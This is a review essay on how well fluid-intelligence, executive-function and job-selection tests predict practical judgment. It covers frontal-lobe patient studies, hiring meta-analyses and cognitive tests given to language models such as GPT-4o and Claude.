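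The patients also did worse on two classic tests of executive function. They made an average of 12.9 errors in card sorting, compared with 8.0 for the healthy group, and produced 34 words in verbal fluency, compared with 42. When the researchers used regression to adjust for fluid intelligence, the difference in card sorting was no longer significant (p = 0.36), and the difference in fluency narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The patients' poor card sorting, at least, seems to mostly reflect a general loss of fluid intelligence.

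The result for fluency is more doubtful. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports a large fluency deficit in frontal patients that remained after the same kind of adjustment (p < 0.001). *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that fluid intelligence cannot fully explain performance on fluency tests.

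Roca and colleagues also gave the Hotel task to 20 of their patients and to a new group of healthy people. Each participant had 15 minutes to try five activities involved in running a hotel, such as compiling bills, sorting coins for charity and proofreading. They didn't have time to finish all five, so the goal was to do some of each. They also had to remember to press a button to open the garage doors after six minutes and close them after twelve. A cover hid the clock, but participants could lift it at any time.

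In the Hotel task, the ideal was to spend three minutes on each activity, and the score was the total deviation from this ideal in seconds. Patients deviated by an average of 585 seconds and healthy people by 319. Hotel scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with fluid intelligence, and patients still did significantly worse after scores were adjusted for it.

Roca and colleagues found that deficits on several short tests also remained after adjusting for fluid intelligence, so the unexplained deficits were not limited to long, open-ended tests. In one short test, the patient had to tap the table when the examiner tapped once and do nothing when the examiner tapped twice. Others involved explaining proverbs or recognising when someone in a story had accidentally said something hurtful. The adjustment did remove the deficit on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people learn from wins and losses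 which decks of cards to choose. A test can therefore involve decisions under uncertainty and still add little to a fluid intelligence score.

Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, repeated the comparison with 32 patients and 30 healthy people. This time the damage could be anywhere in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The patients had an average IQ of 96 on the fluid intelligence test, compared with 107 for the healthy group.

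Their Hotel task had three activities and lasted nine minutes, so the ideal was 180 seconds on each. Patients' total deviation from this averaged 335 seconds, compared with 158 for healthy people. Someone who splits the time equally between two activities and never starts the third deviates by 360 seconds (90 + 90 + 180), and someone who spends all nine minutes on one activity deviates by 720. Patients varied widely, with a standard deviation of 277 seconds, so the average includes both people who managed well and people who barely switched.

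The researchers added two new tests. One presented 12 short stories about everyday situations, with multiple-choice questions about what the characters felt and what would be best to do. Patients chose a wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with 12% for healthy people, and their correct answers took about 50% longer.

The other new test measured how well people could switch away from a task after doing it for a long time. Participants judged either a picture or a word, depending on which corners of a square were slightly rounded, and the task changed after 4, 6 or 12 trials. Healthy people switched as quickly after 12 trials as after 4, but patients took an extra 0.66 seconds. On all three tests, the patients' significant deficits remained after Smith and colleagues adjusted for fluid intelligence.

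### One faculty or many places to fail

Smith and colleagues found almost no significant correlations between the lifelike tests. The only exception was that patients who were slow to answer questions about the stories also tended to be slow to switch after a long spell on one task. This suggests that the results do not reflect a separate faculty of practical judgment that fluid intelligence tests fail to measure. If they did, patients who did badly on one lifelike test should also have done badly on the others.

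The brain scans did not identify a single faculty either. Many demanding tasks engage a network of frontal and parietal regions. Damage to this network predicted lower fluid intelligence (r = −0.53) but did not significantly predict performance on the lifelike tasks. Damage to a different network, which is active when people imagine scenes or think about themselves, had almost no relationship with performance on those tasks, though the researchers had thought this network might matter more. The patients who did worst had injuries scattered across the brain.

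Smith and colleagues therefore suggest that complex tasks are sensitive to brain damage because they combine many mental processes, any of which can go wrong. If an injury had a 10% chance of damaging each process independently, 19% of patients would fail a task that needs two processes, and 65% would fail one that needs ten. If two complex tasks draw mostly on different processes, a patient's failure at one would be a poor guide to their performance on the other.

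This differs from Shallice and Burgess's explanation, in which a single problem, failure to reactivate intentions, causes patients' trouble on both of their tests. The switching test provides some evidence against their view. If patients fail the Hotel task because they get absorbed in one activity, those who were slowest to switch after 12 trials should have managed their time worst. The correlation was −0.01. But the switching test always showed a cue, even if a faint one, whereas Shallice and Burgess's explanation concerns what happens without a cue. The 12 trials also took healthy people only about 40 seconds, much less than the three minutes each hotel activity should take.

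The small sample also makes the low correlations less decisive. Among patients, deviation on the Hotel task correlated at 0.31 with the time taken to answer questions about the stories. With 32 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.59, so the true relationship could be anything from none to fairly strong. Chance variation in a single attempt at a test can also hide a relationship. However, when Smith and colleagues averaged the scores from two attempts at the Hotel task, which should have reduced this problem, its correlations with the other tests were still low.

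Roca and colleagues found more evidence of a common factor. For the five tests on which deficits remained after the adjustment, they calculated how far each person scored above or below the level that fluid intelligence predicted. When they pooled patients and healthy people, all ten correlations between these differences were positive, with a median of 0.30. Among patients alone, the median was only 0.14 and three of the ten correlations were not positive. Patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe tended to do worse (r = −0.59), but Smith and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their own sample of only 14 frontal patients.

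Studies of cooking also give mixed results. Fortin and colleagues found that patients with head injuries did as well as healthy people on standard tests but were worse at cooking a meal, as Doherty, Barker and colleagues (2015) recount in *The cooking task*. When Chevignard and colleagues observed patients in a hospital kitchen, scores on a version of Six Elements predicted their errors, cooking time and dangerous behaviour. This suggests that at least some lifelike tasks share something important, though it could be several processes rather than a single faculty.

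Both explanations could be right about different patients. Shallice and Burgess examined three people in detail and ruled out some of the obvious alternatives. Smith and colleagues studied people with many kinds of injury, and a specific problem that affected only a few of them would hardly show up in the averages. Still, many points of failure seems the better general explanation of the group evidence, because nobody has yet found a common factor that explains most of the deficits.

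A good test of practical judgment could support trust in a person across many kinds of work if that judgment were one faculty, but if people fail complex tasks for many different reasons, passing one lifelike test is only weak evidence about another task. Smith and colleagues recommend that clinicians use lifelike tasks alongside traditional tests to predict difficulties at home. This is a sensible way to detect problems, but by their own results a patient who does well on the Hotel task could still be unable to cook safely, so watching the patient cook would be a better way to check.

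Neither Roca and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues recorded how their patients managed at home or at work. The Hotel task is more realistic than card sorting, but it is still a short test with an examiner present, and participants know they have to divide their time. The two studies show that fluid intelligence scores leave out something that affects performance on such tasks, but not how much of everyday failure this accounts for.

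Researchers write up these cases from daily life because the contrast between the patients' test scores and their behavior is striking. Patients whose scores match how well they function are much less likely to become case studies. EVR and the three patients of Shallice and Burgess therefore refute the claim that good scores guarantee good judgment, but we can't use these cases to estimate how often people with good scores have poor judgment.

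Brain injury may also separate abilities that normally go together. In healthy people, the same genes, upbringing and education may strengthen both tested ability and judgment, so a good score can be evidence of judgment even if different parts of the brain support the two. An injury can destroy judgment and leave tested ability intact, and a good score is then no longer evidence of judgment. An employer choosing among healthy applicants therefore has much less reason to distrust a high score than a doctor assessing someone like EVR does.

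## How well tests predict daily functioning and job performance in large samples

Some brain-injured patients score high on tests but have poor judgment, and large samples are needed to measure how closely scores and judgment usually match. Clinical psychologists have compared scores on tests of executive function with ratings of everyday behaviour. Occupational psychologists, who have far more data, have compared test scores with job performance.

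### Executive tests and everyday behaviour

Parents, teachers, relatives or the people being assessed rate executive functions by filling in questionnaires about daily life. The BRIEF, a questionnaire about children, includes scales for inhibition and for planning and organising. If these questionnaires measure the same abilities as tests like card sorting, people who do well on the questionnaires should also do well on the tests.

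Toplak, West and Stanovich (2013), in *Do performance‐based measures and ratings of executive function assess the same construct?*, collected 20 studies that had used both performance tests and ratings, 13 with children and 7 with adults. Of the 286 relevant correlations, only 68 (24%) were statistically significant, and the median was 0.19. With a correlation of that size, test scores account for less than 4% of the variance in ratings. In the bell-curve model described earlier, 56% of people with above-average test scores would have above-average ratings, compared with 50% by chance. Eleven of the samples mixed patients with healthy people, which usually raises correlations.

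Toplak and colleagues concluded that tests capture how efficiently a person's cognitive abilities work, while ratings capture how well the person pursues goals. This fits the frontal lobe paradox, in which patients do well while an examiner supplies the structure. *Assessment of executive functions in school-aged children* summarises a similar view held by the psychologist Russell Barkley. He thinks that ratings reflect long-term aims in areas such as work, money and bringing up children, and that tests reflect more basic mental processes that make self-control possible.

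An earlier review, *The ecological validity of neuropsychological tests* (Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe, 2003), was more favourable to tests. It found that many tests predict everyday cognitive skills moderately well, especially when the test and the outcome concern the same ability. It found only six studies of executive tests. According to *Ecological Validity of Virtual Reality Daily Living Activities Screening for Early Dementia* (Tarnanas, Schlee and colleagues, 2013), all six reported significant associations between test scores and ratings by clinicians or relatives, but test scores were not significantly related to self-ratings. The two reviews may disagree less than they seem to, because a correlation as small as 0.2 is statistically significant in a sample of 100 people.

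Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe also distinguish between verisimilitude, how closely a test resembles everyday life, and veridicality, how well its scores predict everyday functioning. A designer can give a test verisimilitude by setting it in a shop or a kitchen, but the test's veridicality has to be measured and may be low.

Tarnanas and colleagues built a lifelike test in which older people had to escape from a virtual apartment block during a fire. They tested 72 healthy people, 65 with mild cognitive impairment and 68 with mild Alzheimer's disease. Scores correlated at 0.32 with a standard scale of everyday functioning. The researchers call this correlation strong, but it corresponds to only about 10% of the variance. The sample ranged from healthy people to people with dementia, which should have raised the correlation. The researchers had also used a pilot study to choose a scoring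 formula whose results correlated strongly with another measure of daily activities.

*EPELI* reports that children who performed a virtual reality task less efficiently tended to have more executive problems, as rated by their parents. An earlier sample that included children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had shown the same association, but other associations from that sample did not reappear among typically developing children.

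### Whether the ratings or the tests are at fault

One reply to Toplak and colleagues is that the ratings are too subjective to serve as a standard. Buchanan (2015), in *Self-report measures of executive function problems correlate with personality*, found that in people without a clinical condition, self-reported executive problems correlated with personality but not with test performance. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* cites Duckworth and Kern's meta-analysis of 282 samples, in which correlations between executive tests and self-reports ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. Soto, Kofler and colleagues (2020) ask in the subtitle of *Executive Functioning Rating Scales* whether such scales are "ecologically valid or construct invalid".

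Other people's ratings also have problems. In *Preschool executive functions and longitudinal school functioning*, parents and teachers rated the same children, and their agreement on the overall score was only 0.30, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Some disagreement is expected because parents and teachers see a child in different settings. But some of the teachers' ratings were weakly, though significantly, associated with the corresponding test, while none of the parents' ratings examined were. Teachers' ratings were also more consistently associated with later difficulties at school.

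*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) argues that the laboratory tasks experimenters like best are often poor at measuring differences between individuals. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. The experiment works well because almost everyone slows down. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that an average delay of, say, 30 milliseconds is easier to detect when everyone's delay is similar. But that similarity also means the task cannot reliably show who has better control.

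The usual way of scoring these tasks makes this worse. A person's Stroop score is the difference between two reaction times, one with conflicting words and one without. Suppose each time has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that scores from two sittings would correlate at 0.9. Suppose also that the two times vary equally between people and correlate at 0.8, because quick people are quick at both. The reliability of the difference is only (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, because subtracting one time from the other removes most of the real differences between people and leaves the noise.

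Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a test has a reliability of 0.5 and a rating has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as 0.19. With these reliabilities, measurement error would partly explain the low correlation that Toplak and colleagues found, but the corrected correlation would still be low.

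Some researchers have made the tasks more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that tasks redesigned to make people attend more to the conflicting information could measure individuals reliably in fewer than 100 trials each. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, several measures of attention control that avoid difference scores were reliable and correlated with fluid intelligence. These tasks would allow a fairer comparison with everyday behaviour, though a reliable score can still fail to predict it.

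In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) gave 522 people 37 behavioural tasks and 22 questionnaires, many of them about self-control and impulsiveness. Results from the tasks and questionnaires were only weakly related, and the questionnaires were better at predicting real-world outcomes, as the same group notes in *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data*. However, *Measuring self-regulation in everyday life* describes the questionnaires' predictions as modest. The outcomes were also self-reported, so people who describe themselves favourably would do so both in the questionnaires and when reporting outcomes.

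Teachers' questionnaires avoid that problem. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that, in French schools with many low-income pupils, teachers' ratings correlated more strongly with behaviour and school outcomes than pupils' own questionnaires or a behavioural task did. Researchers had predicted that teachers' ratings would be the worst of the three. Teachers may have had an advantage if they also influenced the outcomes, for example by giving marks, but they had also watched the pupils for a long time.

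The length of observation could explain much of the gap. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* points out that a laboratory task records behaviour in a single session, while even a questionnaire about recent behaviour may cover four weeks. Testing conditions are also unusual. *Marrying Past and Present Neuropsychology* notes that clinicians normally test people in a quiet room without distractions, which may help those people do their best but may not show how they cope elsewhere.

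A weak correlation is a problem for someone deciding whether to trust a person with an extended task, whether the tests or the ratings are inaccurate. If the ratings are inaccurate, good test scores may predict everyday judgment better than the figures suggest, but these studies can't show that they do.

### Mental ability and job performance

Job performance is a more useful criterion, because employers need people to do particular work and have reasons to track how well they do it. General mental ability is a person's overall level across tests of reasoning, vocabulary, arithmetic and similar skills, and is closely related to the general factor *g*. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized decades of research and reported a validity coefficient of 0.51 for general mental ability as a predictor of job performance, a result that has strongly influenced hiring.

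Newer estimates are much lower. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues put the coefficient at 0.31. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain the revision for a wider audience in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The studies behind the original figure were all at least 50 years old, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the coefficient at 0.22 in studies from this century.

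All three coefficients are larger than the correlations researchers observed. In the data from this century, which cover 40,740 people in 153 samples, the average observed correlation was 0.16. Researchers adjust such figures upwards for two reasons. Supervisors' ratings of performance contain errors, which weaken correlations just as unreliable tests do. The people in a study can also differ less from one another than the applicants an employer chooses between, a problem called range restriction.

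Suppose a firm tests 1,000 applicants and hires the 500 with the highest scores. If it had hired everyone, scores would have correlated at 0.5 with job performance. Researchers can measure performance only among the 500 hired, whose scores vary about 40% less than those of the whole group, so the correlation they find is about 0.33. If they know how much the spread has shrunk, they can calculate the original 0.5, which is the figure the firm needs when it chooses between new applicants.

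A second firm might hire its staff without the test, give it to them later and also find a correlation of 0.33. The test did not narrow the range of scores among these staff, so the correlation may need almost no correction. If researchers apply the first firm's correction, they will report 0.5 when the right answer is close to 0.33.

Sackett and colleagues found this mistake in earlier meta-analyses. About 80% of the studies tested current employees, as the second firm did. But only studies of applicants recorded how much hiring had narrowed the range of scores, so researchers usually calculated the correction from those and applied it to every study. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for estimating one, accepting that some of their figures might be too low.

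The lower figure for this century may have a different cause. Sackett and colleagues discuss an early version of that analysis, whose researchers suspected that work had changed. The old studies mainly covered manufacturing jobs, where supervisors could judge performance largely by the quantity and quality of output. Modern jobs involve more teamwork, so ratings are more likely to reflect cooperation and helpfulness, which may depend less on mental ability.

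### Methods closer to the job

The revision changed both the estimates and the ranking of the selection methods. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows the value that the coefficient exceeds in about nine out of ten settings, according to the 2022 estimates.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in nine of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
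| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions, often about how they handled a past situation, and the interviewer scores the answers in a fixed way. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job. Both methods, like job knowledge tests, draw on the content of a particular job. Sackett and colleagues conclude that sampling the job generally works better than measuring a broad ability the job seems to require. This supports the earlier point that predictions are safer when the test resembles the work.

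The coefficients behind these averages vary widely between settings. For structured interviews, the middle 80% ran from 0.18 to 0.66. Some of this variation probably comes from how well employers designed the interviews, and some from differences between jobs or in how researchers measured performance. An employer can't assume that its own structured interview will predict performance as well as the average one. SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, published an account of the revision that calls for research into why these interviews vary so much.

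Using the new estimates, Sackett and colleagues calculated that combining six selection methods, including a mental ability test, a structured interview and an integrity test, would give a validity of 0.61. That is high for the field, but in the bell-curve model about 29% of above-average scorers would still perform below average.

Leaving the ability test out of this combination would lower the validity only from 0.61 to 0.56, compared with a drop from 0.66 to 0.46 under the older estimates. Of the methods that Sackett and colleagues compared, ability tests had the largest average gap between Black and white candidates (0.79 standard deviations), so an employer may decide that the test's effect on who gets hired outweighs the small gain in accuracy.

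### The case that the new estimates are too low

In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski (2023) argues that employers select people for mental ability even without testing it. They ask for educational qualifications, which partly reflect ability, and hold interviews, in which able people tend to do better. People also move towards jobs that suit their abilities. As a result, current employees in the same job may differ less in ability than applicants do, and much less than people in general. If so, a study that doesn't correct for this will underestimate how much ability matters to job performance.

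Sackett and colleagues accept that indirect selection can have this effect, but they think it is usually small. They calculate that it becomes important only if the employer hires very few applicants and chooses them on a basis that correlates at more than about 0.7 with the test. They consider correlations below 0.5 more typical. If a firm hires the top half of its applicants on a basis that correlates at 0.5 with ability, the spread of ability is only about 8% smaller among those hired than among all applicants.

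The size of the correction also depends on the question. An employer wants to know how well a test distinguishes between applicants. If people with low ability rarely apply for engineering jobs, including them in the calculation would make the test look more useful to an engineering firm than it is. But someone who asks how much ability matters to engineering in general would want to include them. Kulikowski's argument about people choosing suitable jobs is a stronger objection to using the estimates for this general question than to using them for hiring.

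Kulikowski also objects that comparing 0.51 with 0.31 is unfair. The older estimate was for jobs of medium complexity, while the newer one combines jobs of all kinds, and ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs. That is a good reason not to apply 0.31 to every occupation. It may be too low for extended tasks with many competing goals, which are presumably among the more complex kinds of work.

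Even a generous correction would not raise the correlation in this century's data to the old figure of 0.51. Adjusting the observed correlation of 0.16 for errors in supervisors' ratings, using a reliability of 0.6, and then for the full range restriction in the example of the first firm raises it to about 0.33. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* corrected the studies of applicants for range restriction and still arrived at 0.22. The exact figure remains uncertain, but 0.51 is no longer a reasonable estimate for jobs in general.

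Kulikowski also gives practical reasons for keeping ability tests. A small firm can buy one ready-made, while a good structured interview takes time and skill to develop. He thinks a standard test leaves less room for interviewers' prejudices, and so may be fairer despite the differences in average scores between groups. Sackett and colleagues agree that the tests still have uses, particularly for jobs with long and expensive training, because studies have long found that ability predicts learning well. But they note that nobody has yet checked those findings for the same errors in correction.

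### Whether good judgment is separate from intelligence

Mental ability might predict job performance only moderately because good judgment is partly a separate trait. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who also co-wrote the 2013 review of executive tests, argue that intelligence tests measure how well people can reason when they try, but largely don't measure whether they are inclined to stop and think.

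The best-known question of this kind comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, so the main difficulty is noticing that the first answer needs checking.

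Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, review evidence that tests of decision-making add information to measures of ability. In one study they cite, people who made better decisions on a set of test problems reported fewer bad outcomes in their lives, even after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. Some reasoning failures also seem almost unrelated to ability. For example, intelligent people are about as likely as others to favour arguments for opinions they already hold.

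Burgoyne and colleagues gave 331 people ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and attention control (staying on a goal and resisting automatic responses). The participants also took four tests of rationality, which here means reasoning that follows the rules of logic and probability. In one, they chose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule was true. Another tested whether they would wrongly judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, and the other two tested whether they would ignore how common something is.

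The researchers then estimated latent variables, which represent what several tests have in common. This removes much of the error in individual tests, so unreliable scores alone can't explain a low correlation. They found a common ability behind some, but not all, of the rationality tests. This ability correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence, so the two shared about 29% of their variance.

The strength of that relationship suggests that judgment of this kind is related to intelligence but distinct from it. Attention control explained all of the relationship between working memory and rationality, and part of the relationship between fluid intelligence and rationality. This fits the idea that people need to resist an obvious answer to find a better one. But attention tests measure whether people can override an automatic response when told to, while Stanovich and West are interested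 in whether people do it without being told.

Factors other than a disposition to reflect could explain the remaining 71%. Burgoyne and colleagues point out that people can also fail rationality tests because they lack knowledge, such as how to reason about probabilities. The study covered only a few kinds of error, while Stanovich has listed more than 30 biases and rules of thumb, so a different selection of tests might have given a different correlation. Fast answers also aren't always careless. In research that Burgoyne and colleagues describe, people with higher ability were more likely to get reasoning problems right by intuition, perhaps because practice had made the correct method automatic.

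Rationality tests come closer than matrix puzzles to one part of practical judgment, because people have to notice for themselves that their first answer may be wrong. But the problems are still short, and test takers know there is a puzzle to solve.

### What supervisors' ratings miss

Studies of job performance follow people doing real work, which should make them better evidence about practical judgment than any puzzle, but most rely on a supervisor's overall rating. Sackett and colleagues complain that researchers often don't report what the rating covered. It might cover only how well employees did their assigned tasks, or also whether they helped colleagues and followed the rules. An employee could get a good rating for being fast and reliable in a job where somebody else made all the difficult decisions.

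Supervisors also disagree with one another. Sackett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlated at 0.61 on average for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managerial jobs. An earlier analysis found a similar difference between simple and complex jobs (0.60 and 0.48). Simple output is easier to measure. The number of items supermarket cashiers processed per minute correlated at 0.80 between different weeks. So measures of job performance seem to be least reliable in the jobs that probably require the most judgment.

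Statistical corrections can allow for disagreement between supervisors, but not for something that all the supervisors have missed. A manager who cuts maintenance to meet this year's budget may impress every supervisor now, and the machines may not break down until the year after next. If ratings often reward decisions like this, a test could predict ratings well and still be a poor predictor of judgment. A test might also predict good long-term decisions that supervisors fail to recognise, in which case its correlation with ratings would understate how well it predicts judgment.

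Some studies avoid ratings by watching people work. In a large American military project in the 1980s, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer checked off each step. This gives a more objective record, but it measures maximum performance, the psychologists' term for how well people do when they make a full effort for a short time. Typical performance is how well they do over months of ordinary work, when effort varies and often nobody is watching. Sackett and colleagues expect mental ability to predict maximum performance better than typical performance, because typical performance depends more on effort. The soldiers also didn't have to decide what needed repairing.

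## Cognitive tests and benchmark correlations in language models

Clinicians can interpret a score on a test of executive function because they know how healthy people and patients usually perform. Researchers have given many of the same tests to language models, which don't have a brain that can be injured or an earlier level of health from which to decline. A clinician's interpretation of a score may therefore not apply to a model.

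### Clinical tests on early chatbots

In *Challenging Large Language Models' "intelligence" with human tools*, Loconte, Tribastone and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the tests that Italian clinicians use to assess prefrontal functioning. GPT-3.5 scored well above the human average on some tests and in the impaired range on others. It planned poorly and had trouble recognising absurd statements and working out what people intended. GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, scored within the normal range on everything except planning, so most of the apparent impairments are now mainly of historical interest.

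Planning test scores are hard to interpret even when people take the tests. In the Tower of London, a person moves coloured balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. *No Plan, Yet Human* (2026) reports that a robotics model with no planning component can predict how people fail on this test. The model takes whichever step seems to bring it closest to the goal. A low score may therefore reflect something other than poor planning.

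In the best-known study of this kind, *Age against the machine* (BMJ, December 2024), Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point dementia screening test on which 26 or more counts as normal. ChatGPT 4o scored 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 25, Gemini 1.5 scored 22, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The article is partly a joke, and suggests that Gemini may have rapidly progressing dementia because two versions released less than a year apart differed by six points. But it also concludes, apparently seriously, that chatbots' cognitive impairment may make them less reliable at medical diagnosis.

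The chatbots lost many of their points on drawing. In the trail-making task, a patient draws a line that alternates between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B and so on). All five chatbots failed to draw it, but Claude described the correct solution in words, so it had apparently managed the alternation, which is what makes this a test of executive function. ChatGPT 4o copied a cube correctly only after the examiners told it to use text characters. The cube is worth one point, so this hint may have decided whether ChatGPT 4o passed.

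Other answers would be symptoms only if a person gave them. When the examiners asked where they were, Claude replied that it would depend on the user's location. The researchers compare this to patients with dementia turning a question back on the doctor, but Claude's answer is reasonable for a program that runs in distant data centres.

Zhang, Qiu and Zhao compared GPT-4o with 1,970 people on several laboratory tasks in *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models*. In the Stroop task, conflict between a word and its ink colour slowed people by 52 milliseconds and GPT-4o by 89. In people, the delay reflects the extra work of ignoring the word. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so its response time depends largely on the length of the reply and how busy the servers are.

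People remembered a running series of items better when each stayed on screen for 1,750 milliseconds instead of 750. GPT-4o did equally well at both speeds, presumably because it receives the items as text and display time doesn't affect it. GPT-4o also made no errors on the go/no-go task, in which people must respond quickly to one signal and hold back at another. People find holding back difficult because they have to stop a movement they have already prepared, which GPT-4o doesn't have to do.

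Besides reaction times, Zhang and colleagues examined perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the text it is producing, as a possible sign of something like mental effort. Perplexity proved an inconsistent sign of effort. It rose on conflicting Stroop trials, as expected, but fell as a memory task got harder, even though GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 100% to 82%.

### Failures of memory, control or understanding

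That memory task was the n-back, in which a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5 did badly when n was 2 or 3, and concluded that its working memory was limited to about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models were doing the wrong task. They gave GPT-3.5 and seven open models sequences of 24 letters and had them name the earlier letter they were comparing each one with.

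All eight models named the right letter every time in the 1-back task. In the 2-back task, the four weakest named the right letter at most 15% of the time. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, almost always used the letter immediately before, so it was in effect doing the 1-back task. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time. After seeing worked examples of easier versions, it judged 85% of letters correctly in a 10-back task, where always answering "different" would have scored about 67%. But the earlier letters stayed in the text the models were reading, so the test did not require them to remember anything in the human sense.

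Gemma 2 27B, a middling model, started with the 2-back task but drifted into the 1-back task about halfway through. When the researchers planted 1-back answers in its record of earlier responses, it became more likely to keep giving 1-back answers. An agent on an extended task also reads a record of its own actions, so it could keep repeating an early mistake in the same way. Giving it a longer context may not help. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested how well models report the latest value of something that has changed many times, and suggests that a longer context alone does not stop old values from interfering.

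In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with human data. The text version of the Stroop task named the ink colour instead of showing it. An item might state that the word "BLUE" appears in red ink and ask for the ink colour, much like the examples in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026). People are slow at the original task because they read words automatically, while naming colours takes effort. The text version gives both the word and its colour in writing, so it no longer creates a conflict between reading a word and seeing a colour.

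When the word and colour conflicted, the models' average accuracy still fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. The models answered with the distracting word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. This looks like a real failure to follow an instruction when misleading text is present. However, 51 of the 54 models answered without any intermediate reasoning, so the average may not apply to models that reason first. The three models that did reason were the only ones better than people at telling true matches from near misses in the 2-back task.

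Similar tasks don't always produce similar results. In the flanker task, a person responds to a central symbol and ignores its neighbours. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that models were right only about 40% to 60% of the time when the neighbours conflicted with the centre, roughly what guessing between two responses would achieve. But Hou and colleagues found that conflict in their version raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points for models and 5.9 for people, a difference that could be due to chance.

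Some language models have patterns of ability that are not found in people. The models in *CogBattery* repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but reversed three digits correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. It would often be wrong to assume that a model that can repeat nine digits can also reverse three, though a clinician could reasonably assume this about a patient.

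They found that models' stated confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. This matters for practical judgment because a worker who can't tell when an answer is doubtful won't know when to ask for help. If we pick one of a model's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right answer has the higher stated confidence about 57% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 71% for people and 50% for chance. In a separate task that offered a low or high wager on each answer, 37 of the 54 models chose the same wager every time. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers about as well as people's confidence did, so the weakness was partly in how models reported confidence.

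### Card sorting with cards and with tools

In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave the card-sorting test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model sorted 64 cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. The researchers varied whether the models saw pictures or read descriptions, and whether they answered immediately or reasoned step by step.

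| Condition | Models' average scores |
|---|---|
| Pictures, immediate answer | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Descriptions, step-by-step reasoning | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Thirty healthy people | 0.95 |

The same three models would count as severely impaired in one condition and healthy in the other. An examiner who tested them only with pictures and immediate answers would have mistaken a problem with the format for a problem with flexibility. The researchers also found that models could imitate various impairments when told to play a patient, so a low score can also result from an instruction.

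High scores may reflect familiarity with the test, since card sorting dates from the 1940s and models have probably read about it. Dayan and colleagues saw a similar sign of familiarity when Gemini identified one of their test images by name. To address this problem, Hao and colleagues disguised the cards as alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The results were similar, so the models were probably not relying on familiar wording. But they could still have learned the general strategy of trying another rule after an error, as people do when they have taken the test before.

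A test can also be easier than it looks. In an early version of a deduction task in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, a model could get all 800 questions right without deducing anything, by answering "true" whenever a word appeared in the premises.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on card sorting, matrices and a search for tokens hidden in boxes. On the text versions, the best models matched or exceeded the human range on all three, though the human groups had only 9 to 11 people. The models did worse with pictures. In one condition of the search task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when text described the same boxes. The researchers interpret such gaps as evidence that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. A simpler explanation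 for GPT-5 is that it misread the pictures, since it searched almost perfectly when it had the information in words.

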